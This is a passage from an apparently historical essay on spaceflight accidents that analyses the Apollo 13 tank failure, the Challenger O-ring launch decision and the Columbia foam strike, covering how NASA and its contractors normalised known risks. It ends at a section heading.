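Those requirements were a poor fit for the tank. NASA had written them mainly for the cabins of the command and lunar modules, where the aim was to stop a fire from spreading. The rules for materials in high-pressure oxygen required a history of use without fire or explosion and tests of whether friction or impact would ignite them. Nobody tested whether an electrical fault would ignite the materials in this tank. North American had reviewed the service module's fuses and circuit breakers in 1967 to prevent electrical fires, but the fan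 fuses still allowed an arc strong enough to ignite Teflon.

The board concluded that the examination after the 1967 fire had missed the tank's deficiencies. It also found a similar combination of high-pressure oxygen, Teflon and electrical wiring in the valve module that supplied oxygen to the fuel cells. This suggests that the reviews had a general weakness and had not simply overlooked one unusual tank.

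### What preparation did achieve

The lunar module, built to support two men on the Moon for two days, had to keep three men alive for the four-day journey home. The crew had three checklists for powering it up, but none suited the emergency. Controllers in Houston directed the crew to particular pages and left out the unnecessary steps, which cut the work to less than an hour.

An emergency checklist for saving power was also on board. The crew used it, with minor changes, to cut the lunar module's power use to about a fifth of normal, which also saved cooling water. When they released the module, it had about four and a half hours of power, five and a half hours of water and 124 hours of oxygen left. The board judged that the earlier contingency plans and checklists had been adequate to extend the module's life support well beyond its normal limits.

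Engineers and controllers improvised other measures. The crew needed 85 hours of carbon dioxide removal, of which the lunar module's canisters could provide only 53. The command module had enough canisters, but they did not fit the lunar module's equipment. Engineers in Houston worked out how to build an adapter from materials on board, and after the crew fitted it, the carbon dioxide pressure fell from 7.5 to 0.1 millimetres of mercury. Controllers also devised a procedure, not in any checklist, for recharging the command module's batteries from the lunar module.

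Within 12 hours of the accident, support staff had a first set of re-entry procedures, which backup astronauts tried in simulators. Most of the steps came from procedures NASA had already developed and tested. The Apollo Flight Journal records Houston reading Haise the preparations for the lunar module, including a modified version of its 30-minute activation checklist. None of this planning prevented the accident, but it gave people tested steps they could rearrange quickly.

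Timing also helped. Lunar module controllers were on duty only because the crew had been due to enter the module. At another time on the outward journey, assembling a full team would have taken at least half an hour. After a landing, the crew would have left most of the module's supplies on the Moon.

### The four questions

Analysts had identified the rupture of an oxygen tank as a hazard, so a longer list of hazards would have changed nothing on that point. They accepted the risk because they misjudged the effects of a rupture, and they had not identified a fire inside the tank as a hazard.

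Several organisations knew parts of the mechanism, but nobody had put them together in an analysis of the tank. Beech had both the 65-volt requirement and the order for the switches. It had also seen a heater short-circuit while testing an earlier tank, because someone had apparently scraped the insulation. Fan motors of this type had a record of electrical faults in acceptance tests. NASA and North American knew from the Apollo 1 fire how dangerous a spark could be near combustible material in oxygen.

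Managers relied on the second tank, on the low likelihood of a rupture, and on heater switches they had not examined. The second tank provided false redundancy, because the event that destroyed one tank also disabled the other. A low rate of random failures is weak evidence about the safety of a tank that people have damaged, and the board found that the accident was not "a chance malfunction in a statistical sense" but the result of an unusual combination of mistakes and an unforgiving design. The switches suited the original 28-volt supply but became unsuitable when North American changed the specification.

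The board recommended removing the wiring and unsealed motors from contact with the oxygen, or otherwise ensuring that an electrical fault could not start a catastrophic fire. It also wanted NASA to re-examine every system that held dense oxygen. If a critical subsystem behaved abnormally during final launch preparations, the board wanted staff to present all of that subsystem's earlier anomalies, including those already explained, and an expert who knew it in detail to take part in the decision to fly.

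## Why did Challenger fly with a seal already listed as critical?

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas leaked through a joint in its right booster rocket. More than three years earlier, NASA had listed the joint's seal as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Most of the evidence about why NASA flew the seal anyway is in the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

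### How the joint worked

Morton Thiokol, the Utah contractor that made the booster motors, shipped each one as four steel segments full of solid propellant. Technicians at Kennedy Space Center stacked the segments, forming three "field joints" in each booster. At each joint, a rim on the upper segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped slot on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter inch thick, ran around the booster in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang to seal the joint. Putty between the segments' insulation was supposed to keep burning gas away from the O-rings.

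The rings had to move to seal the joint. The designers expected gas pressure at ignition to push on the putty, compressing the air behind it and driving the first (primary) ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If that ring failed, the second was meant to do the same.

The rings had little time to seal, because the gap was growing. The pressure bent the tang and the inner leg of the clevis apart, an effect called joint rotation. In the joint that failed, the gap could open by up to 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 at the secondary, and it finished opening about 0.6 seconds after ignition. A ring could seal only if it sprang outwards as the metal moved away, or if the gas pushed it into place before the gap became too wide.

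A squeezed O-ring springs back five times as fast at 75°F (24°C) as at 30°F (−1°C). The failed joint was also very tight, partly because its segments had grown with reuse. The rings probably filled their grooves, leaving no space for gas to get behind them and push them into place. In investigators' tests, small-scale joints with that fit did not seal at 25°F, and they sealed consistently without letting gas past only at 55°F and above. Looser joints sealed in most tests even at 25°F, so the danger came from the combination of cold and a tight fit.

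The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F. Cameras recorded smoke coming from the joint 0.7 seconds after ignition. Flame appeared at about 58 seconds and soon breached the external fuel tank.

### The joint that opened instead of closing

Thiokol won the booster contract in 1973, largely on cost, with a joint based on the one in the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket. The Titan joint had one O-ring. Thiokol added a second, which NASA's selection officials praised because technicians could test the seal by pumping gas between the two. But the Titan's insulation fitted together tightly enough to keep most of the gas pressure off its O-ring, and the shuttle's did not. The shuttle's tang, the tongue that fits into the next segment, was also longer, to make room for the second ring, and bent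 more easily.

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Its engineers had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches. They doubted that this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests to investigate it.

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He drafted two memos that his branch chief signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The second, a year later, reported that the secondary ring could completely lose contact with the metal. Investigators found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received them. In February 1979 an O-ring manufacturer told Ray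 that the gap was larger than any it had dealt with. A NASA review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint in 1980, and the programme replied that the tests it had done or scheduled were enough.

### From 1R to 1

On 24 November 1980 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R on its Critical Items List, which meant that the second ring counted as a backup. But according to the entry itself, nobody could verify the backup once the motor had reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told the commission that he would have classified such an item as Criticality 1.

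Tests in May 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring stopped working after the joint rotated. On 17 December 1982 they changed the joint's grade to Criticality 1 and listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so it needed a waiver. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, argued in writing for keeping the design, citing the Titan's record, leak tests and test firings of the motor. He also cited a test result suggesting that the second ring would stay in contact after all.

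NASA headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the shuttle's sixth flight. Two officials told investigators that it was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied this. Weeks recalled that people in the programme regarded the booster as one of their least worrying components.

The new grade did little to change what people believed. Glynn Lunney, who managed the programme when NASA granted the waiver, still expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept calling the joint 1R for years. Engineers on both sides of the argument judged the second ring only by the geometry of the metal and did not consider how temperature affected the rubber. A reader of the December 1982 entry would therefore have learned that a leak could be fatal, but not that cold made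 one more likely.

### How damage became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring, the deepest erosion anyone found in a field joint before the accident. Marshall did not enter the erosion in its problem-tracking system, and no one reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight.

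After more erosion on the tenth flight, in February 1984, Thiokol presented a calculation that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 per cent, and a later test raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. But the calculation assumed that the ring had already sealed when the jet struck it. Gas streaming past an unsealed ring, which engineers called blow-by, removes rubber much faster.

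The pre-launch leak test, a safety check, was making the erosion worse. Putty could hide a leaking ring during the test, so technicians raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and those holes focused hot gas on the rings after ignition. One of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint. The commission put the rate after the change at more than half of flights, though its flight-by-flight list shows six of fifteen. Thiokol and Marshall understood this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

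Temperature became a concern after a flight in January 1985 launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints (blow-by), and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, and judged the condition undesirable but acceptable. An 18-page briefing to Marshall's managers mentioned the cold, but by the time the matter reached headquarters on 21 February, the briefing had been cut to one chart that did not mention temperature. The chart justified the risk partly by redundancy that the joint no longer officially had.

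Thiokol then measured how well an O-ring stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Their report is dated June 1985.

### The constraint and its closure

In the same month, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. This joint connects the motor to its exhaust nozzle and has its own pair of rings. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had also eroded the secondary ring.

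Marshall responded in July with a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint for Challenger's last flight and the six shuttle flights before it. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, knew about the constraint. The commission found no mention of it in any readiness briefing.

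The constraint covered the nozzle joint but not the field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that a failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the field joint. He replied that engineers had blamed the nozzle joint's leak test, which was run at only 100 pounds per square inch and could miss a bad ring. The field joints were already tested at a higher pressure.

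On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives. On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of seal erosion. They called the lack of a good second seal in the field joint the most critical matter but still concluded that it was safe to fly. Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals, but one of its members, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on 1 October with the word "HELP!" because the work was getting so little support.

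On 10 December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, though it said a full solution would take some time. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell told the commission that he drafted the request because Marshall had asked for it. Marshall's records show the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch.

Mulloy testified that the staff who ran the system had made the closing entry by mistake, and that this was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. The dates fit this explanation badly, because the top-level review took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry, although the system had already recorded Thiokol's request in December.

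### The evening before launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at Kennedy might fall to about 20°F overnight. They arranged a telephone conference with NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy, which began in earnest at 8.45 p.m.

Boisjoly explained that a cold, hard ring would take longer to seal. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, gas might reach the secondary ring only after the joint had opened too far for that ring to seal. Thiokol estimated that the secondary ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, that it was less likely to seal after that, and that it had only a slight chance after 0.33 seconds. Boisjoly also described the grease between the rings on the 53°F flight, which had turned black over as much as 110 degrees of the joint's circumference. Lund presented the company's recommendation not to launch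 with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a primary ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the colder flight was much worse, but he could not put a number on his concern when asked. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although in a test device rather than a real joint. He argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Witnesses remembered him asking whether he should wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

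Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and the discussion took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were having no effect. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as it had ever lost and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position to seal the joint if the primary failed.

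Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its motor was ready, but that night he had felt obliged to prove it would fail. Launch-day discussions about ice on the pad were similar. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not assure NASA that falling ice was safe, and the commission thought NASA appeared to be asking for proof that it was dangerous.

When the conference resumed, Kilminster recommended launching and nobody on the line objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, continued to argue with Mulloy and Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz. The two NASA managers telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, and apparently did not mention the O-rings. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the conference.

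### What the damaged flights could not show

The argument about temperature rested on a comparison of the flights that had suffered damage. Seven flights had damage in the field joints:

| Flight | Joint temperature | Field-joint O-rings affected |
|---|---|---|
| 51-C | 53°F | 3 |
| 41-B | 57°F | 1 |
| 61-C | 58°F | 1 |
| 41-C | 63°F | 1 |
| STS-2 | 70°F | 1 |
| 41-D | 70°F | 1 |
| 61-A | 75°F | 2 |

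The table leaves out every flight without damage, and all of those were warm. This hides the trend, because the damaged flights alone are spread across both ends of the temperature range. According to the commission, only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, compared with all four of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300.

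Damage was more common on cold flights even among the 15 flights that had the stronger leak test. These included all four cold flights, which all had damage, and 11 warm flights, only two of which did.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. In their introduction, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, they explain that people at the conference left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights carried no information about temperature. Cherry adds that the misleading shape of the incomplete chart depended heavily on one point. If the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two, even that chart might have suggested the right answer.

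Dalal and his colleagues used the 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be examined, because one pair had been lost at sea. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event depends on some quantity. If *p* is the probability that a ring suffers heat damage and *t* is the joint temperature, the model takes the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

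where the data determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that damage becomes less likely as the joint gets warmer, and they found strong evidence of such an effect. A damaged ring does not by itself destroy the shuttle, so they went on to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure of a field joint. At 31°F, the forecast temperature, it was at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

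The 13 per cent figure is an extrapolation, because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer. The analysts also knew how the flight had ended, even though they used only data from before it. Still, Thiokol and NASA already had everything they needed for a rough version of the calculation. It would also have changed the argument, since Boisjoly's opponents wanted a number and he had only a physical explanation. A risk of one in eight would have been very hard to accept, even though it would not have proved that the joint would fail.

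### Did people break the rules or follow them?

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the O-rings' recent history or the engineers' opposition, and would probably not have launched if they had. Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. Both organisations accepted growing risk because earlier flights had survived, which the physicist Richard Feynman, a commission member, compared to Russian roulette.

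Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, gave a competing account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Year after year, Marshall and Thiokol engineers examined each new case of seal damage, found an explanation and a safety margin, and declared it an acceptable risk through the proper procedures. Each decision became the standard for judging the next. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In her view, the participants on the evening before the launch applied the usual rules of engineering argument, under which an engineer's hunch about how the seals would behave counted for little without figures.

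For the years up to 1985, the evidence mostly supports Vaughan. The waiver went through headquarters, and the August 1985 briefing gave officials there a detailed history of the erosion. Before one readiness review, Mulloy demanded a summary of every incident, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide them. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of earlier experience. Procedure also allowed Mulloy to lift a constraint after addressing it in a readiness review.

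The commission has the better case on what senior managers were told in the final year. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, and Marshall did not. Reinartz admitted he had decided not to pass on Thiokol's objections. Aldrich testified that critical problems were supposed to come to him. But the reporting rules were scattered over many documents, and a 1983 change had removed much of what Marshall had to report, so it is not always clear who broke a rule.

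The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem was concealment, better reporting would have stopped the launch. On Vaughan's account, better reporting might only have sent the same reassuring conclusion higher up, as the August briefing did. Aldrich noted that Marshall had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to his office.

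### The audit of 1988

The Rogers Commission wanted NASA to review all its critical items and hazard analyses, with outside auditors checking the work. The National Research Council, which did the audit, found that decisions to grant waivers were subjective, with few consistent criteria for approving or refusing them. The decisions depended almost entirely on the FMEA and the written case for keeping the part, when they should have drawn on all the available evidence about risk, including the hazard analyses. The auditors also thought these written cases leaned towards proving a design safe and sometimes left out significant evidence against it.

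The 1982 case for the field joint fits that criticism closely. McIntosh relied on the Titan joint, although the shuttle's joint put more pressure on its rings and bent more. He did not mention the erosion on the second flight as a reason for doubt, and the process did not require him to look for such reasons.

Another weakness was that thousands of critical items carried the same grade, with no ranking to show which were the worst. In May 1987 NASA presented a method for ranking them. The National Research Council called the method a significant step forward but suggested ways to make it simpler and clearer. It also used the O-rings to illustrate how trend analysis and probability estimates could help.

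### The four questions for Challenger

NASA had identified the hazard in a formal document and correctly stated its worst effect. The document did not list cold as a cause, but the warning was strong enough without it. NASA flew anyway, so the accident is a case of an unheeded warning.

Ray and his colleagues had understood since 1977 how the joint opened. Thiokol's engineers had measured the effect of cold on the rubber by June 1985, and they explained it to NASA the night before the launch. Unlike the people who each knew part of the Apollo 13 problem, they had worked out the mechanism and were speaking directly to the managers responsible for the booster.

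Managers relied on the second ring, on a calculated limit on how much a ring could erode, and on the earlier flights. The second ring was not an independent backup, because the same cold slowed both rings while the same pressure opened the gap beside them. The erosion limit applied only to a ring that had already sealed. Managers took the survival of the earlier flights as evidence of a safety margin, but the gas reaching the rings was a sign that the joint did not work as designed. None of those flights had launched with its joints below 53°F.

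## How did falling foam become an accepted risk before Columbia?

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 on a research flight, STS-107. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the leading edge of the orbiter's left wing, breaching it. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas flowed through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside. The orbiter broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

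The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge that workers shaped by hand around the fitting where two struts joined the front of the orbiter to the tank. The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F (−183°C) and liquid hydrogen at −423°F (−253°C). Without foam insulation, thick ice would have formed on the tank and could have broken off at launch.

Two materials protected the orbiter during re-entry. Light, brittle tiles covered most of the underside, and a thumbnail could mark some of them. The leading edges of the wings got hotter and had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a much tougher composite. Before the accident, nearly all of NASA's discussion of foam was about the tiles.

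### A rule that no flight met

The design rules required a tank that shed no debris from its critical zone during launch, apart from slight erosion caused by heating. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no shuttle mission had met the debris requirements. The designers had also assumed that only tiny particles would hit the orbiter, and they specified a heat shield that could withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. The foam that hit Columbia's wing weighed about 1.7 pounds and, at 750 feet per second, carried more than two million times that energy.

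Debris damaged Columbia so badly on the first shuttle flight, in April 1981, that technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty clearing the vehicle for launch if they had known how much debris to expect. Photographs of later flights show foam coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

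The largest pieces included those from the left bipod ramp, which lost foam on at least seven flights:

| Flight | Date | Foam missing from the ramp area | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Closed the problem after repairing the tiles |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | A hole up to 28 inches wide, extending into the ramp | Made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Closed the problem under two different labels |
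| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | Assigned a study, due after the next launch |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | About 1,200 cubic inches | Analysed the strike during the flight |

Only 72 flights had images good enough to show whether the left ramp had lost foam, and it had on about one in ten of them. NASA staff had overlooked two of the losses until the board asked them to review the images again.

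### From a danger to a repair job

When NASA classed an event as an in-flight anomaly, a named part of the organisation had to resolve it before the next launch or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. After STS-7, orbiter managers reported the ramp problem as resolved because technicians had repaired the tiles, but their paperwork did not address why the foam had come off. The managers had treated the damage as the problem, and technicians could always repair damage on an orbiter that had landed.

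At the Challenger inquiry in 1986, Arnold Aldrich, then the shuttle programme's manager, used NASA's handling of foam as an example of good risk management. He described how NASA had traced damage on the orbiter's underside to pieces of foam up to a foot long and then discussed what repairs would be acceptable.

The most serious warning came from a different source of debris, insulation from the nose of a booster, which hit Atlantis on STS-27R in December 1988 and left 707 marks, 298 of them more than an inch across. It also knocked off a tile where a thick aluminium plate happened to cover an antenna. The commander, Robert Gibson, believed hot gas might have burned through without the plate. Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm the day after launch. The investigating team recommended that NASA look for design changes to eliminate debris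 or limit its effects.

By the end of 1990 NASA was describing foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning work to finish between flights. On STS-50 in 1992, a piece of foam from the ramp caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, and two offices closed the matter with incompatible conclusions. The Integration Office, which handled problems involving more than one part of the shuttle, called it an "accepted flight risk". In Integration Hazard Report 37, the formal record of debris damage to the heat shield, its staff noted that the gouge was shallow and blamed poor venting of the foam. The External Tank Project concluded that the loss was "not a flight or safety issue".

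Foam loss did not fit NASA's own definition of either label. An accepted risk was a threat that NASA understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur. A problem was not a safety-of-flight issue if NASA understood it and knew it was harmless to the vehicle and crew. But foam loss was common, and engineers did not properly understand why it happened. Their favoured explanation, trapped gas, did not hold up well in tests after the accident.

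By 1993 managers were closing foam anomalies because the damage was "in-family", or within earlier experience. That experience consisted of breaches of the design rule, so each new breach made the next one easier to accept. The board saw this as the same normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan had described in the O-ring decisions.

NASA did respond to unusual amounts of damage. After STS-87 in November 1997, inspectors counted 109 pits more than an inch across and classed the damage as outside experience. Engineers traced it to a new gas used to make the machine-sprayed foam, and over nine flights they thinned and vented the foam on the affected part of the tank. Managers closed the anomaly when the shedding fell back to its usual level. By then they accepted the usual amount of damage in practice, although the written rule still allowed none.

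In 1992, after Atlantis returned from STS-45, inspectors found two gouges in one of the RCC panels on its wing leading edge, the larger nearly two inches long. NASA closed the case as unexplained and probably caused by orbital debris. Laboratory tests later found steel, aluminium and titanium in the panel but did not establish where they came from. The metal makes foam an unlikely cause, but the gouges showed that impacts could damage the panels in service.

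### STS-112 and the case for flying again

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, foam from the left ramp hit the ring that joined the tank to one of the boosters and tore a hole four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as managers had done with every earlier ramp loss they knew about. The programme's control board, chaired by shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, refused. It instead assigned the tank project an action to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

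Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying STS-113 at its readiness review on 31 October. According to his slides, foam had never been a safety issue, the ramp's design and manufacture had not changed, experienced workers had applied the foam, and the chance of losing ramp foam was the same as before.

Most of these points were irrelevant to the danger, and the claim about the design was wrong because NASA had changed the ramp since the earlier losses. The workers' experience was not reassuring, because foam had also come off ramps they had worked on. If the chance of foam loss was unchanged, it was still roughly one in ten. The record of safe landings was evidence that the shuttle could survive ordinary foam strikes on its tiles, but it was weak evidence about what a large piece would do if it hit a more vulnerable place.

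The headquarters safety office also presented a 99 per cent probability that the same area would not shed foam. According to the board, the office used the 61 flights since the last ramp loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses. It treated the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, as equally likely to fail, and it ignored flights without pictures. The office probably reached its figure by counting one loss among 122 ramps, which is just under 1 per cent.

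Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the reasoning at the review. The participants agreed to call foam an accepted risk instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and the launch went ahead. Despite the stricter label, engineers did not change the tank or revise Hazard Report 37. NASA had a procedure for redoing a hazard analysis when a design changed, but none for redoing it after an anomaly.

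STS-113 launched at night, and no camera recorded whether its tank shed foam. The documents for Columbia's readiness review did not mention the foam loss on STS-112, because the rules did not require managers to discuss an open "action".

Schedule pressure probably played a part. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a module of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew before they exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but many employees described it in detail. The board believed the employees, though its evidence that the schedule affected the foam decision is circumstantial.

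### The strike as analysts saw it

Analysts noticed the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. No camera had a clear view of the impact, because one had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. Over the holiday weekend, Boeing analysts estimated that the debris was about 20 inches long and traveling at about 750 feet per second. Both estimates proved accurate.

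To estimate the damage to the tiles they used Crater, a formula that engineers had adapted from an Apollo-era equation for micrometeoroid impacts:

*p* = 0.0195 · (*L*/*d*)⁰·⁴⁵ · *d* · *ρ*⁰·²⁷ · (*V* − *V*₀)²ᐟ³ / (*S*¹ᐟ⁴ · *ρ*ₜ¹ᐟ⁶)

Here *p* is the depth of the hole, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the foam, *ρ* is its density, and *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface. *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, *S* is the tile's strength under compression, and *ρ*ₜ is its density. Engineers derived the constant 0.0195 from experiments.

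Crater could not be trusted outside the conditions of the tests it was based on. Those tests fired pieces no larger than 3 cubic inches at single tiles, and the formula was validated only up to a diameter of 2 inches. The foam that hit Columbia had about 400 times the volume of the largest test pieces, and the analysts entered a diameter of 6 inches. Only the foam's size was outside the validated range, as its speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within it.

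NASA had not tested larger pieces because people did not believe debris that large could hit the orbiter. A 26-inch piece gouged Columbia's tiles in 1992, but a test series in 1999 still used only pieces within the old size limit.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself. The team discounted the result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in the small-scale tests and did not allow for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true of small debris, but the team had no evidence that either would hold for a piece 400 times larger. The Boeing analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it here. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and the team did not ask the more experienced California engineers to check the analysis.

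The analysis of the leading edge was weaker still. It relied on a similar formula from 1984, based on tests with ice cylinders less than an inch thick and under four inches long. This formula predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate an RCC panel. Of the 15 possible strikes the team examined, one hit a panel, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate the panel at that angle. But the piece that hit Columbia weighed about 20 times as much as one of those ice cylinders.

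The team presented its results on 24 January. One slide's title referred to the "conservatism" of the test data. The foam's volume, then estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, appeared only near the bottom, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, later suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant. After the presentation, Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, summarised the findings aloud for the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight, and mentioned that there was a lot of uncertainty. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. The minutes did not include this discussion.

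### Three requests for pictures

Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the US military could have tried to take from the ground or from satellites. They asked three times:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photographic analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
- On 21 January Bob White, of the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, head of shuttle integration in Houston, on behalf of engineers on the Debris Assessment Team.
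- Later that day Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, e-mailed his own engineering managers, using the word "beg".

Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. On 22 January Ham asked several managers whether they had a requirement for pictures. None did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known its members wanted pictures. According to notes the board obtained, she also said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

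The engineers heard that to get pictures they had to show a "mandatory" need, which meant proving that the damage was dangerous, and they could not prove that without the pictures. Challenger's engineers had faced much the same reversal of the burden of proof. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Mission Control told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

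By 27 January Rocha and his colleagues had accepted the conclusion that the strike was not a safety issue, although most still wanted the pictures. The managers had not examined the weaknesses of the analysis that reassured them, but they did not simply overrule a unanimous warning.

Ham's belief that nothing could be done was also untested. After the accident, NASA studied a possible rescue at the board's request and found that ground crews working around the clock could have prepared Atlantis for launch by 10 February, five days before Columbia ran out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide. A rescue would have required early proof of the damage, faultless preparations and a willingness to expose a second crew to the same foam hazard. A makeshift repair by spacewalkers would have been much riskier.

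### Firing foam at a wing panel

Before the accident, NASA had never tested the leading edge with a large piece of foam. In July 2003 the investigators did so at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, firing a block of about 1.7 pounds from a gas gun at an RCC panel at close to the impact speed in the accident. The foam punched a hole about 16 inches across.

The test showed that light foam could break a hard panel, which managers had believed impossible throughout the flight. It did not prove exactly where the foam had hit Columbia or how large the hole in its wing was. NASA could have run the test years earlier, since foam, spare panels and a suitable gun were all obtainable.

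### The study that ranked the tiles

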